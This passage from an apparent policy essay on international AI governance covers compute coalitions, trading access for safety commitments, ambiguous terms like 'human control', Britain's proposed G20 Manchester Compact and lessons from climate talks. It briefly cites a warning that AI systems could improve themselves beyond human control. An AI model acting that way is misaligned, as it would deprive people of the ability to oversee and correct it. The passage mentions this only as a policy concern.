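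The smallest powerful coalition might also leave China out. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies build up AI infrastructure together, and argues that they have only a narrow window to pull ahead. Such a group would have at least 72% of the computing power and fewer political differences to settle. But it would probably make a US–China agreement harder, since its purpose is to beat China, which would have to sign.

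### Access and training in exchange for safety commitments

Most governments ask mainly for development and equity, rather than protection from catastrophe, when they address AI in the Security Council and in summit texts. Governments also ranked capacity-building first in their written submissions to the Geneva Dialogue. These priorities suggest a bargain in which the AI powers provide computing time, training and money, and other states accept safety commitments in return.

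Earlier treaties have exchanged help for commitments. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, partly in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries' costs. The protocol's success may owe less to this bargain than it seems, though. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the protocol mostly formalized reductions that polluters were ready to make anyway.

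One objection is that most states have no frontier AI to make safe. If Malawi promises not to train a dangerous model, it gives up nothing, so an American negotiator may wonder what the United States would get in return for its own concessions.

Smaller states could offer valuable help with enforcement, for example against chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An agreement to limit or track chips would therefore need cooperation from countries that trade or host them, including those that don't develop models. These countries could commit to sharing customs records, allowing inspections of data centres and reporting incidents in exchange for access.

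The case for Global South participation rests on those countries' own interests as well as on what they can do for the AI powers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that countries end up depending on systems and rules designed for other societies. The European Union's rules, for instance, may not suit a state with different social norms and little capacity for enforcement. The paper reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, so the same rule could also affect daily life there very differently. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), and an agreement between its two main producers would give most of those countries no say.

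Participation would probably also change what counts as safety. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which Okolo and Raji summarise, groups risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. These risks include water shortages near data centres, unemployment and the loss of local knowledge. A negotiator who offered African governments computing time in return for a promise about runaway AI would leave out most of the risks in their strategy.

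Including non-frontier states slows negotiations and gives more governments a chance to object. Okolo and Raji's argument is mainly about fairness, and it doesn't show that a broad agreement would require much of its members. Gilligan's point that members can have different obligations partly addresses this, because frontier states could accept strict limits while others accepted lighter duties.

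Recent evidence on whether governments would take this bargain is discouraging. The Second Committee's split vote in November 2026 showed that many developing countries will not support a text merely because it promises them technology. The United States, which would have to supply much of the access, opposes central control of AI by international bodies. But it wants to sell its technology abroad, so it might accept an exchange that looked like a commercial programme. Poorer governments would then have to decide whether subsidised American AI would reduce the dependence they complain about or make it worse.

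### Agreeing for different reasons

States can sign the same agreement even if they frame AI risk differently. A government worried about extinction, one worried about foreign control and one worried about unemployment could all support independent testing of AI models. They could publish separate statements of their reasons alongside a short list of common commitments. The United States and China did something similar in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, where they set out their separate views on Taiwan and other disputes in a single document.

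How differently two governments frame AI risk is therefore a poor predictor of whether they can agree, as the New Delhi signatures and the votes on military AI showed.

Shared wording can also hide disagreements that cause disputes later. "Human control" might mean that a person approves every strike, that a commander sets the limits beforehand, or only that someone can switch the system off. If two governments sign without choosing one of these meanings, each can accuse the other of breaking the agreement while believing it has complied. The Washington Naval Treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, and the signatories then disputed what Japan could build on its Pacific islands. But clearer wording would not have prevented the deliberate violations in shipbuilding.

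Negotiators can test whether two countries understand a phrase the same way by asking officials to apply it to specific cases. Suppose officials from each country separately judge which of 20 imaginary systems would break a rule that uses the phrase. One system might be a drone that chooses its target inside an area that a commander has approved. If the officials agree on 18 of the 20, the phrase means much the same to both. If they agree on 11, which is little better than chance, they have agreed only on the wording. Negotiators could correct for chance agreement in the same way researchers do when they compare coders. Diplomats might refuse to answer, since vagueness is sometimes the only reason they can sign, but a refusal would also be informative.

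Governments' different reasons for joining also affect how long an agreement lasts. A government that joined to attract investment may leave if the investment doesn't come, even if the danger that worried its partners has grown. This is a reason to tie the shared text to concrete benefits for each group, though that again raises the question of who pays.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

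The British proposal for the G20 falls between a deal among the AI powers and a universal one. The G20's 19 countries are 10% of UN members, but they have about 58% of the world's people and, because they include the United States and China, at least 82% of the computing power. The European Union and the African Union are also members. Counting their member states would bring the total to 96 of the UN's 193 members, though most of these have no G20 seat of their own.

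On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Governments and the public should hear about risks and incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

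Overall, the announcement uses the catastrophic-risk frame most strongly. Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control. The development frame comes second, with references to healthcare, jobs and growth. The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks fit none of the four frames. Burnham said elected governments should shape AI's future, but this doesn't count as the sovereignty frame because it was not a complaint about foreign control.

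Equity is almost absent from Britain's announcement. The closest it comes is an offer to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries, which it presents as a way to make models safe. India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union all belong to the G20, and their governments have mostly asked for access and a say in the rules. If Britain wants their active support, it will probably have to add something on computing power or funding.

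*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker". The principle of human control is a sensible place to start, since Trump and Xi have both accepted some version of it. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact, much as it helped to block a treaty mandate in the weapons talks. The easiest text to pass would repeat what the United States and China have already said, so it would be shallow. The guardrail on independent checks would be deeper because companies would have to open their work to outsiders. The announcement mentions no penalty for a government that fails to carry it out.

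Another difficulty follows from Putnam's theory. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Other governments may ask why they should accept rules that Britain hasn't yet imposed on its own developers. But a signed compact could help Burnham pass a law at home, as the Bonn deal helped reformers in 1978.

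### What climate negotiations suggest

Governments have negotiated on climate change under a UN convention since the 1990s, so researchers have many more speeches and outcomes to compare than they do for AI. *States' interests at international climate negotiations* (Genovese 2014) used governments' written documents to measure their bargaining positions. *The multifaceted nature of global climate change negotiations* (Bagozzi 2015) applied topic models to national speeches at the UN's climate conferences. Its results suggest that a single scale from "for" to "against" leaves out much of what governments negotiate about, as Finke and Risse found for disarmament.

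Members of a negotiating group can hold very different positions. On climate, the Group of 77 includes both oil exporters and small islands threatened by rising seas. Both want money from rich countries, but they disagree about how quickly the world should stop burning oil. The group also makes joint statements about access to AI, but many of its members did not vote for the Russian draft in November 2026. An analyst who assigned the group's statement to every member would have missed that division, so it is worth measuring each state's position even when a group makes a joint statement.

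The positions governments take in international forums have also been a poor guide to ratification. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. American negotiators accepted the Kyoto Protocol that December and the United States signed it the following year, but no president sent it to the Senate for ratification. Someone who had read only the diplomats' speeches would have expected the United States to take part, but the Senate vote correctly predicted, before the negotiations had finished, that it would not.

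Climate research also bears on whether talk of catastrophe makes cooperation more likely. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett 2012) showed that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a catastrophe if they know exactly where the threshold is and the benefits of avoiding it are high, because each country knows that its own failure to contribute could cause the catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change this result, but uncertainty about the threshold usually causes coordination to collapse, because no country can tell whether its contribution will matter. In an experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), fear of crossing a known threshold similarly made collective action "virtually assured".

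Frontier AI currently looks more like the unfavourable case. There is no agreement on where Burnham's tipping point lies, and the AI Security Institute has told the government that present safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Barrett's result carries over, more frequent warnings of catastrophe in UN speeches would not by themselves make a strong agreement much more likely. A test that showed how close a model was to improving itself without human help might do more, if rival governments trusted the result. Britain says the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which could be a first step towards such a test.
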